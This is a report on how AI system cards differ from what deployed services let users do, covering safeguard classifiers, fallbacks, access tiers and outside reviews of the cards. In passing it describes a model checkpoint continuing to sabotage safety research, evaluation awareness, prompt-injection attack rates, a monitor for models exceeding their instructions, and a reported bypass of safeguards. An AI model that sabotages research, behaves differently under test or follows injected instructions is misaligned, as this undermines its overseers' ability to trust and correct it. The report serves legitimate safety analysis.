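# Gaps between the capabilities reported in AI system cards and those available in deployment

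## What a system card describes and what a user can reach

A system card is the report that an AI developer publishes with a new model, covering its capabilities and risks, the tests the developer ran, and the safeguards around the model. Many of the test results come from a version of the model that most customers cannot use. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of test trials. Fable 5, the version on general release, has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). But on most interfaces the service passes requests of this kind to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 8.8% of trials. Anthropic did not score Fable 5 on this test, but inferred that its result would be nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8.

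Reported capability is what a developer, in a system card or launch post, credits a model with doing under the conditions of a particular test. Exposed capability is what a given class of user can get from the deployed service. The size of the gap depends on the class of user, since a vetted security company and a free user of a chat app have very different access. They use different configurations, meaning the weights together with the safeguards, tools, settings and access rules around them. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two configurations of one model, and Anthropic labels them as such, so a gap need not involve concealment.

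### From model cards to system cards

The system card grew out of the model card, a record of one or two pages that *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed developers attach to each machine-learning model they release. People had been discovering faults in commercial systems, such as face recognition that failed on darker-skinned women, only after the systems were in use. Users could learn from a model card beforehand what a model could and could not do. The card would identify the version, list intended and unsuitable uses, and break down test results by group and by condition. The paper's two worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments, and with narrow models like these, people use more or less the same system that was tested.

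That stops being true when a product contains several models and a good deal of other software. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, proposed "System Cards" that would describe a system's components and how they interact. Meta, their employer, presented the idea to the public in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), with the ranking and recommendation services behind its apps in mind. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, explain the reasoning with the common comparison of a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car.

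The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, adopted the same distinction in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Responding to the agency's request for public comments, OpenAI had said that such documents should in most cases cover the system and not just the model, because a system's effects also depend on access controls, use policies and monitoring.

The system card attached to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4-early, a version from before the safety work, with GPT-4-launch, the version OpenAI released. When asked how to launder money on a website without detection, the early version answered and the launch version refused. OpenAI warned that it had hand-picked such examples. The outside experts it recruited from August 2022 to test the model worked with early versions and precursors of the launch version. Some of the evidence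 about GPT-4's capabilities therefore came from models that customers would never use.

The documents have since grown much longer. Anthropic's card of June 2026 runs to more than 300 pages and includes assessments of weapons-related knowledge, cyberattack skills, honesty and the model's welfare. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that practice varies between companies, with Google mostly publishing model cards and Microsoft publishing "Transparency Notes". The name "system card" doesn't fit many of the tests, because developers deliberately switch off the parts of the system that surround the model.

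### From trained weights to a served product

The tested version of a model can diverge from the version users get at several points between training and use. Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. Anthropic tests the final snapshot unless it states otherwise, but the exceptions include some of the most closely watched tests. For its June card, experts tried to get weapons-related biology information from an earlier snapshot. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also ran its cyberattack exercises on early snapshots. Outside testers need time before a launch, so they probably can't always have the finished model.

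Refusal training comes next and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This makes testing harder, because a missing answer could mean that the model refused or that it failed. One remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Anthropic used one for its expert biology tests. It had not directly compared that version with the final Mythos 5, though it expected the risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar.

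In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI instead detected refusals and counted them as correct answers. On 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, Astra scored 55.78% before this adjustment and 63.11% after it. OpenAI treats the adjusted score as an upper bound because the model might have answered some of the refused questions incorrectly. A customer would probably get results closer to the lower score, or below it if other safeguards also blocked answers.

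Those other safeguards sit outside the model. A safeguard classifier is a detector that flags requests or activity in a risky area. It can trigger a block or a fallback, in which the service sends the flagged request to a less capable model. A developer can leave the classifiers off during a test, in which case the score measures the model without them.

A model also needs a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that lets it work as an agent, with tools, memory and retries. The scaffold matters most in an agentic evaluation, a test in which the model takes many steps with tools to reach a goal, and small choices in its design can change the score. ExploitBench, for example, divides an attack on browser software into 16 measurable achievements. Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 of them in a single uninterrupted attempt, and 10.75 when the scaffold prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped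 early. The gain is small, but a customer whose own software lacks that prompt would not get it.

Another difference is reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation a model uses before it answers. In the original card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI plotted results as a curve across effort levels instead of giving one score, so readers can find the level closest to their own use, though they may not be able to select it. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, it gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for effort, while free users got a new default model for everyday chats.

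Finally, what a user can reach depends on the access tier. Some abilities are open only through trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users a configuration with fewer restrictions. Access can also vary by payment plan, and the service itself can switch models during a session. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described "GPT-5" as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picked between them for each request. Smaller "mini" versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. As a result, two people who asked GPT-5 the same question on the same afternoon could get answers from different models.

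Even if all of these settings match, a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use because it recognizes that it is probably being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic found significant rates of it in Mythos 5, and it did not always appear in the model's written reasoning.

### Two purposes that call for different configurations

Developers test unrestricted versions partly because they use the system card to put a bound on risk, which requires knowing the worst the model could do if its safeguards failed. They compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their own rules call for stronger safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, for example, reached the level that OpenAI calls Critical in cybersecurity.

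A test can't measure a model's full ability if safeguards interrupt it or if the testers make only a half-hearted attempt. Developers therefore put effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Anthropic's June card gives a good reason to count abilities that ordinary customers can't reach. Anthropic judged that a determined and well-resourced state might have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected biological abilities of Mythos 5, for instance by stealing the weights. The classifiers on Fable 5 would not stop someone who had stolen the weights.

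The other purpose, which Mitchell and colleagues started from, is to tell people what to expect from the model they are using. For that, the developer has to test the configuration it ships, at the settings people use.

The two purposes conflict because the same estimate can be cautious for one reader and generous for the other. A score measured with the safeguards off may overstate the danger of the public service, which a regulator can accept, but it also overstates what the product can do for a company choosing a security tool. In tests of harmful output, the published rate instead makes the service look somewhat worse than it is. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking reports how often the model alone broke content rules, and OpenAI expected the rate in production to be lower because further layers of protection would catch some of the violations.

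Developers handle this by choosing a configuration for each test. Anthropic decides according to context whether to evaluate Mythos 5 or Fable 5 and notes the choice each time. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update of ChatGPT, OpenAI reports running its safety tests at the lowest available reasoning effort, because that covers the vast majority of use, and its capability assessments at the maximum, to find an upper bound. Each choice is sensible for its purpose, but a reader who combines the results will picture a model with the capabilities measured at maximum effort and the behavior measured at the lowest, a combination that neither set of tests covers.

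The tested configuration can change within a single chapter of a system card. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, but ran its tests for users under 18 with the under-18 protections in place.

Anthropic found that Fable 5's scores were broadly comparable to Mythos 5's wherever the classifiers did not trigger. For much ordinary work, such as help with a spreadsheet, the Mythos 5 results therefore roughly apply to Fable 5, provided the effort setting is similar. The large gaps are in the areas that the safeguards target.

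### Five kinds of gap

It helps to sort the gaps by cause, because the remedy and the fair complaint differ from one to the next.

Withheld abilities are those that the developer measured but offers to no customer. Examples include the answers that GPT-4-early gave and GPT-4-launch refused, and anything that only a helpful-only model will do. Such results are evidence about risk but are irrelevant to deciding what to buy.

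Gated capabilities are available only to some users. At launch, Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software, and Anthropic was preparing similar access for biologists. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that its use for advanced cybersecurity work would be available first to a group of testers and later to users in the Daybreak Blue programme. The reported scores may be quite accurate for users in such programmes.

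Unvetted customers can sometimes use a restricted model indirectly, through a product built on it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, direct access to Mythos 5.1 requires vetting, but the same model powers Claude Security, a code-scanning product open to every customer on the company's Enterprise plan. Those customers get some of the model's skill at finding flaws but cannot prompt it themselves.

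A gap in test budget arises when the developer uses more computation in a test than users get, and it does not involve safeguards. The August results for GPT-5.6 at maximum effort show this gap for anyone who leaves the effort slider low. Heavy users who get the "mini" versions of GPT-5 are in a similar position. Users can often close the gap by paying more or waiting longer, which does not work for abilities that the developer has withheld.

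A system card goes out of date when the system changes after publication. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic changed the safeguard that covers the development of advanced AI models so that flagged requests would fall back to an Opus model, and it rewrote the passages of the card that described the old behaviour. After the August update, ChatGPT had a newer version of GPT-5.6 Sol than Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI had to tell the two apart by month because they shared a name. Cards are also revised to correct errors when the model has not changed. OpenAI revised the health scores for GPT-6 Astra 19 days after launch because it had misconfigured the original tests.

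Users can also get more out of a model than the developer reported. OpenAI describes its Astra results as a lower bound on potential capabilities, since better prompting, further training, longer runs or another scaffold might draw out more. This can be reconciled with the "upper bound" in the August card, because maximum effort is only the highest setting OpenAI offers, and outsiders may still find methods that OpenAI did not try. The UK AI Security Institute likewise expected that its results from exercises with Mythos 5 would have been better if the model had been allowed to process more text.

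A more disputed example is the "Pro" setting OpenAI sells for difficult work. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, pointed out that the system card for GPT-5.4 covered GPT-5.4 Thinking but not the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro. They found the issue after accidentally spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and noticing how much better Pro did. Readers replied that Pro was probably the same model with a scaffold that runs several lines of reasoning and picks the best, and the authors corrected their post to say so.

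That correction weakens the charge that OpenAI had released an untested model. It does less to settle whether the card describes what subscribers can do, since a scaffold is part of the configuration and can raise the score. In 2025, OpenAI did not rerun its general safety tests on the Pro setting of GPT-5, reasoning that results for the ordinary setting were strong proxies, but it did rerun the biological tests because the extra computation could raise scores and the model was already close to a capability threshold.

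## How a deployed service limits what a model will do

The simplest way to restrict a capability is to hold back the feature that provides it. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it described a model that could take images as well as text, and its technical report included test scores for both. But customers could submit only text at first, and OpenAI opened image input to a single partner, Be My Eyes, which makes an app for blind and partially sighted people. ChatGPT subscribers got image input in September 2023, about six months after the announcement, when OpenAI released the feature with its own system card.

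Current services mostly restrict individual requests, which is harder to notice than a missing feature. A customer may get the model's full ability on one question and a weaker answer or no answer on the next.

### How Fable 5 screens requests

Anthropic screens Claude Fable 5's traffic for harmful cybersecurity work in two stages. It first runs a probe on all traffic, which is a detector that uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it works on a request. When the probe flags something, a language model trained as a classifier examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether the service blocks the request. The probe probably takes less compute because it reuses numbers the model has already computed, and the slower classifier only has to process flagged traffic.

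To train the classifier, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its cybersecurity rules and adapted them to resemble the jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards) that worried it most. It added attacks from its own automated attackers and gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, which it sees as the main route to widespread abuse. Screening continues throughout the session. On ExploitBench, the safeguards intervened after an average of 27 turns, so a user may get partway through a task before the service stops using Fable 5 for it.

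Anthropic's launch post lists other classifiers for biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Fortune (2026) reported that a further safeguard, against helping rivals build frontier AI models, was at first invisible to users.

The biology restriction is especially broad. With earlier models, Anthropic blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but at launch Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic did this partly because of a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Its strongest models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's shell better than specialised protein models did, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic acknowledged that the restriction was too broad and said it had accepted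 this to release the model sooner. While the restriction applies, general users can learn very little about the service from the biology results for Mythos 5.

Anthropic also sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it believes are harmless. Diagrams in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) show a scale from benign requests, through ambiguous ones such as finding vulnerabilities, to harmful ones such as building a chain of exploits. The classifiers block all ambiguous and harmful requests, plus a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign. The margin catches more of the harmful requests that a classifier might misjudge. It also makes jailbreaks less useful, because a jailbreak that only unlocks requests within the margin gives the attacker something that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. Some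 of the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 therefore comes from deliberate overblocking, which Anthropic can reduce without changing the model.

It seems to have done so since. In early use, Fable 5.2 triggered about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2's classifiers still stop exploit writing, most biology research, and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

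The fallback has changed too. Fable 5 sent flagged requests to the newest Opus model, but Fable 5.2 sends flagged security requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, even though Anthropic now sells Opus 5.5. This is probably because Opus 5.5 is also very good at security work. With its safeguards disabled, it rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic keeps the fallback fixed while its best models improve, the gap between reported and available capabilities will widen in the restricted areas.

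### The same block on different surfaces

What happens after a block depends on how someone reaches the model. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, Anthropic has an Opus model answer instead and tells the user which model replied. By default, the Messages API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software, returns no answer, only a reason for the refusal, with a category. Developers can write code that retries the request with another model, or opt in to having Anthropic's servers do this, in which case the response records the switch. Some other Claude interfaces always switch to another model after a block and log an event when they do.

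Fable 5 therefore gives customers at least two levels of cybersecurity capability. Customers who use fallback get roughly what Opus 4.8 can do. In the attack tests in Anthropic's launch post, the company ran Fable 5 in blocking mode, without fallback, and the model made no progress. If a developer hasn't set up a fallback, one blocked request may also halt a long automated job that the weaker model could have continued.

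People who use another company's product built on Fable 5 may never hear about the switch. Anthropic's notice goes to the developer's software, and the developer decides whether to display it.

### The layers around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI designed its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-6 Astra to guard against both misuse by people and harmful actions that the model takes without being asked.

The first layer is refusal training. OpenAI trained Astra partly on simulated agentic tasks based on real traffic, to teach it to avoid risky actions as well as risky answers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak prompts about cybersecurity, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, and a persistent attacker can try many times.

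Classifiers outside the model form the next layer. Fast classifiers check every conversation for material related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If they find any, a slower model trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules identifies the type of threat the response poses and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations, much like Anthropic's probe. When these predict harmful text, the service pauses the answer while a separate check runs, then resumes or blocks it. OpenAI trained the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

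The classifiers restrict more than the model would refuse. For users without trusted access, OpenAI restricts exploit chaining and large-scale vulnerability research by agents. In biology, it restricts help with troubleshooting respiratory virus experiments. Because Astra's virology test asked about this kind of troubleshooting, an ordinary user would probably get much less help than even its unadjusted score suggests.

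The limits also depend on the user. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts that look risky. The model then refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally accept, meaning those that could serve either attack or defense. OpenAI also gave its monitoring more context on these users, since someone can split an attack into steps that each look permissible. An account that crosses a risk threshold may go to automated or human review. OpenAI can then tighten the blocking, remove access to the most advanced biology or cyber abilities, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or close the account. Users whom OpenAI knows or believes to be under 18 get other limits, for example on romantic roleplay.

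Businesses that use the API can lose access because of one person's behavior. *Cybersecurity checks*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, says that OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to a model if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the business labels its traffic with an identifier for each end user, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organization may lose access, for up to seven days unless it appeals. OpenAI also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer, for customers with zero data retention, whose traffic it does not store. Presumably it does this because it can't review their traffic later.

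To deal with the second danger, OpenAI added a misalignment monitor, which checks the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, for instance by deleting files or moving sensitive data. The monitor runs while the model works, so some harm can occur before it intervenes. When it detects something serious, it can pause or end the task. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review what happened and let the task continue, but in the API the task stops.

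OpenAI expected the monitor to raise false alarms, including during long tasks with no obvious connection to security. A customer's long job on Astra can therefore fail for a reason that would not affect a benchmark run with the monitor off.

The monitor's coverage is also uneven. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on launch day, described the monitor as covering all tool-using work in Astra's external deployment. According to the system card, OpenAI does not apply the monitor in the Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In the newer Responses API, developers can send requests with no persistent link between them. The monitor checks these requests and can send an alert, but it can't connect them into one task or pause that task automatically. A developer's choice of interface therefore affects both how often Astra is interrupted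 and how well the monitor can contain a mistake.

### Trusted access and specialist models

Trusted access removes some of these limits. With Daybreak Blue, one level of OpenAI's programme for security work, Astra completed 92% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw is real), up from 2.4%. Even so, it fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks, many of which were beyond the programme's intended scope.

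On September 1, two days before the release, OpenAI published results showing how much better Astra was than GPT-5.6 Sol at writing exploits for recent browser flaws. In a note with the results, OpenAI said that they reflected Daybreak Blue access and "not the default production configuration". The disclosure was clear enough, but most people who could use Astra that week could not have reproduced the result.

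According to OpenAI, approval covers only a particular person or service, working in a particular workspace or API project, with a particular model and product. An approved researcher who moves to another project may therefore be back to standard access. Individuals must also turn on Advanced Account Security. Some model names are aliases that can lead to different models depending on the customer's approval, so two customers may use the same name and reach different models.

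Specialist models need a further level of approval, which OpenAI calls Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue doesn't include it. Before using GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity, a customer must also set up a list of the network addresses that may send requests.

GPT-Rosalind is the equivalent for the life sciences, and OpenAI has loosened its access rules. The version described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) was a research preview for qualified scientists, research institutions and government partners with strong security. In September 2026, OpenAI ended the preview and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). But OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that a subscription doesn't bring automatic access, and that organisations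 with Business or Enterprise agreements have to apply.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, its public index of safety documents, lists cards for GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind-6. These cards need more careful reading than the one for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models that share the same weights. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further, so its biology scores come from a different model than the one in ChatGPT, and removing ChatGPT's safeguards would not reproduce them.

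Anthropic's model names can also be misleading, because the same name can refer to different configurations. Project Glasswing's partners received Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Under the same name, Anthropic planned to give biologists Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards still on, so a biologist in that programme could not have repeated the Firefox result from the system card.

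Anthropic recommended the older Opus 4.8, with approval through its Cyber Verification Program, to security professionals outside Glasswing. Some of the people most interested in the security scores of the newest generally available model were therefore advised to use a different model.

Access to Mythos has since widened. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) still described Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Organisations in either field can now apply for Mythos through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

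Some conditions apply to every user, however harmless their work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required 30-day storage of all traffic, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It wanted the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives, and it promised not to train models on it. A business whose own rules forbade such storage could not have used either model. OpenAI's trusted access also doesn't automatically include zero data retention.

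### Limits of product and price

Other limits have little to do with safety. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* lists the main ones for Fable 5. The model accepts up to a million tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) and produces up to 128,000. It offers five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and took 108 seconds to begin its answer. A user who needs a quick reply may well choose a lower effort level than the one used for a published score.

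How much a lower effort setting affects quality varies by task. Fable 5 beat other frontier models on FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming, even at medium effort. On Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, it did best at high effort, not at the maximum. Anthropic first reported the opposite and corrected the card two days later. A user therefore can't assume that the top setting gives the best result.

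Access also depends on the customer's plan. Anthropic made Fable 5 fully available from the first day to API customers, who pay for what they use. It was less sure that it could meet demand from subscribers, so it planned to include the model in their subscriptions until June 22 and then charge extra through usage credits. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just launched its most powerful Claude ahead of its IPO* explains that how much subscribers can use Fable 5.2 still depends on their plan. API customers pay $8 for every million tokens they send to Fable 5.2 and $40 for every million it writes, twice the price of Opus 5.5. An optional fast mode produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price.

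The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic recommends using Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks and moving up to its strongest model, Fable 5.2, when necessary. For customers who follow this advice, Fable 5.2's published scores apply only to the hardest part of their work.

### The suspension of June 2026

A government order can also take a model out of service. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*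 (2026).

The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

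The disagreement was partly about which capability should count. Mythos 5 had scored very well on exploit tests, and a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards could in principle have given the public access to that skill. Anthropic argued that this bypass had exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Its comparison with other models supports that claim, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The comparison also doesn't rule out that someone would have found a more serious bypass later.

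Access returned in stages, starting on June 26, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 in Anthropic's apps and API, with access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department had dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's list of commitments includes giving the government early access to new models and their safeguards so that it can test both before release.

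Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the Amazon technique. It did so in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on Fable 5 until July 7, after which they needed credits. The system card stayed online throughout the suspension. Its June 11 edition predates the new classifier and describes two models that became unavailable to all customers the next day.

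## What reviews of published system cards have found

While Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline, the Norwegian research institute Simula published a close reading of their system card. Michael Riegler led the review at Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS). *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes the findings, and CAISS lists the full report as *The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*. The reviewers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

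The reviews examined how open the system cards were, whether outsiders could verify the results, and how the developer presented them. Such reviews can find that a card omits something or that its summary doesn't match its tables. Because they were not meant to evaluate the models, they can't establish whether a reported score is right or what a customer would get from the service.

### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

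Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, proprietary methods or large computing budgets. Others come from configurations that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public API.

Outside evaluators with enough money can match the computing budget behind a reported result, but they cannot test a configuration that is unavailable to them. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent evaluators could test Fable 5 but not Mythos 5. Outsiders would face similar obstacles in repeating some of the tests described outside the card's benchmark chapter. For its alignment tests, the UK AI Security Institute used non-public API access that showed the probabilities the model assigned to parts of its output. Some sessions in Anthropic's own audit of the model's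 behavior used copies of the company's internal code.

Developers can have a good reason to keep a test private. Anthropic measured biological design skills on unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, so the model is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Publishing the data would let others check the result but make the test less trustworthy for later models.

Simula found similar practices across the industry, but it found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with others and about contamination, which means that test material has entered a model's training data. It also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination. Anthropic generally took rivals' scores from their developers' own publications or from public leaderboards, so the scores it compares may come from quite different test conditions.

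### Regressions beneath reassuring summaries

Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Its three examples concern sabotage of safety research, prompt injection, and conversations about self-harm. The card supports the criticism to a different degree in each case.

According to Simula, Mythos 5 is about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research. The figure comes from a UK AI Security Institute test that used the model as an AI research agent. The Institute gave the model the beginning of a session in which the agent was already undermining the research, to see whether it would continue. A pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5 continued 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Claude Mythos Preview, its predecessor from April, and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The checkpoint never compromised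 the research when it wasn't given such a beginning.

The Institute called the increase noteworthy but was unsure what it implied for real use, where the model may never encounter a session like that. Simula's summary leaves out this condition, which makes the finding sound considerably worse than it is. But Anthropic left the result out of its executive summary, where it described Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's.

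Prompt injection is an attack that hides malicious instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The card gives these success rates for attacks on the models with extended thinking turned on:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, chance of success within 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding, share of attempts, no safeguards | 0.45% | 0.0% | 7.03% |
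| Computer use, share of attempts, no safeguards | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.14% |
| Browser use, share of attempts, no safeguards | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Browser use, share of attempts, with the safeguards then deployed | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

In the executive summary, Anthropic highlighted the benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, on which Mythos 5 had the best result so far. But Claude models had scored near the maximum on that benchmark for several releases, so it no longer separates them well. Anthropic also mentioned in the summary that Mythos 5 fell between the two older models on coding and computer use, but did not mention the browser results there.

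Later in the card, Anthropic called Fable 5 its most robust generally available model against prompt injection. The browser results don't support this. With the safeguards then in use, attacks succeeded far more often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, which was also generally available. Anthropic acknowledged the gap next to the table and developed updated safeguards that stopped every attack in the test. Simula was therefore right about the framing, although Anthropic had published the figures that showed the problem.

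The criticism is weakest on self-harm. Anthropic admitted these regressions in the executive summary and said it had largely fixed them by changing claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives there. Those changes mainly apply to people who use Anthropic's own app. Businesses that build on the API write their own instructions and probably wouldn't get the fix automatically.

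Simula also objected to a safeguard that reduced performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This appears to be the restriction on AI development work, which Anthropic changed to a visible fallback on June 11. Simula's summary describes the models as already shut down, so Simula published it after that change. The objection fits the first edition of the card but not the one online at the time.

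Simula saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the pattern extends across the leading developers.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

Comparing system cards can show which developer discloses more, but it can miss an important detail that every card omits. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a fixed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test relates to, the test's construction and grading, elicitation, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the developer's interpretation. A reviewer gives each criterion one point, half a point or none.

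The elicitation criteria are the most directly relevant to differences between tested and deployed models. A developer has to identify the versions it tested and state whether any was identical to the released model. If none was, it needs to estimate how their capabilities differ from the released model's to get full credit. It also has to list the safeguards that were active and disclose whether the testers tried to get around them.

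For full credit, a developer must also report the limits on time and tokens. In a sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, an imaginary developer reports allowing 16,384 tokens per response, double its standard deployment limit, and 120 seconds instead of the 30 allowed in deployment. Two short phrases like these would be enough to show a reader how far the test limits exceeded those in deployment.

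McCaslin and colleagues warn against reporting only the results obtained with safeguards on, because they make a model look less dangerous than it might be once someone discovers a jailbreak. For instance, a model might fail a test of dangerous biological knowledge after its developer tries to remove that knowledge. An attacker may still be able to recover the knowledge, so the low score would give false confidence.

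McCaslin and colleagues want developers to keep testing models with safeguards, since these tests show how the protections affect safety and usefulness. Ideally, a developer would test both with and without safeguards. Testing only an unrestricted version can mislead because customers don't use that version and because it may not show the most that the released model can do. In two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's card for o1, a reasoning model from 2024, the version with safety measures scored higher than the version without them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model never to refuse may damage its performance.

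Anthropic's June card would get a mixed result under STREAM. Anthropic states which scores it considers notable on its automated tests for known biological threats, which helps readers interpret the results. On the two long virology tasks, for example, it considers scores above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91. But Anthropic refers readers to earlier system cards for a detailed description of the tests. STREAM gives no credit for information that appears only in another document, because readers should find all the evidence in one place.

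The standard's first version covers benchmarks, so it doesn't fully apply to exercises in which experts work with the model. Anthropic's biology assessment relied heavily on such exercises. The standard also scores only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a complete account of a badly flawed test.

### Missing settings across thousands of results

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked at reporting on a much larger scale, covering about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. After reviewing 52 papers on how to report AI evaluations, they built a system that collects results from different sources and checks what information comes with them. Riegler, who led the Simula analysis, is one of the many co-authors.

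Much of the work was matching model and benchmark names across sources. A model may be listed as "gpt-4" in one source and "gpt-4-0613" in another, and one benchmark name can cover several different tests. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH refers to the accuracy that the testing company Artificial Analysis reported on the advanced part of MATH-500, a shorter version of the benchmark.

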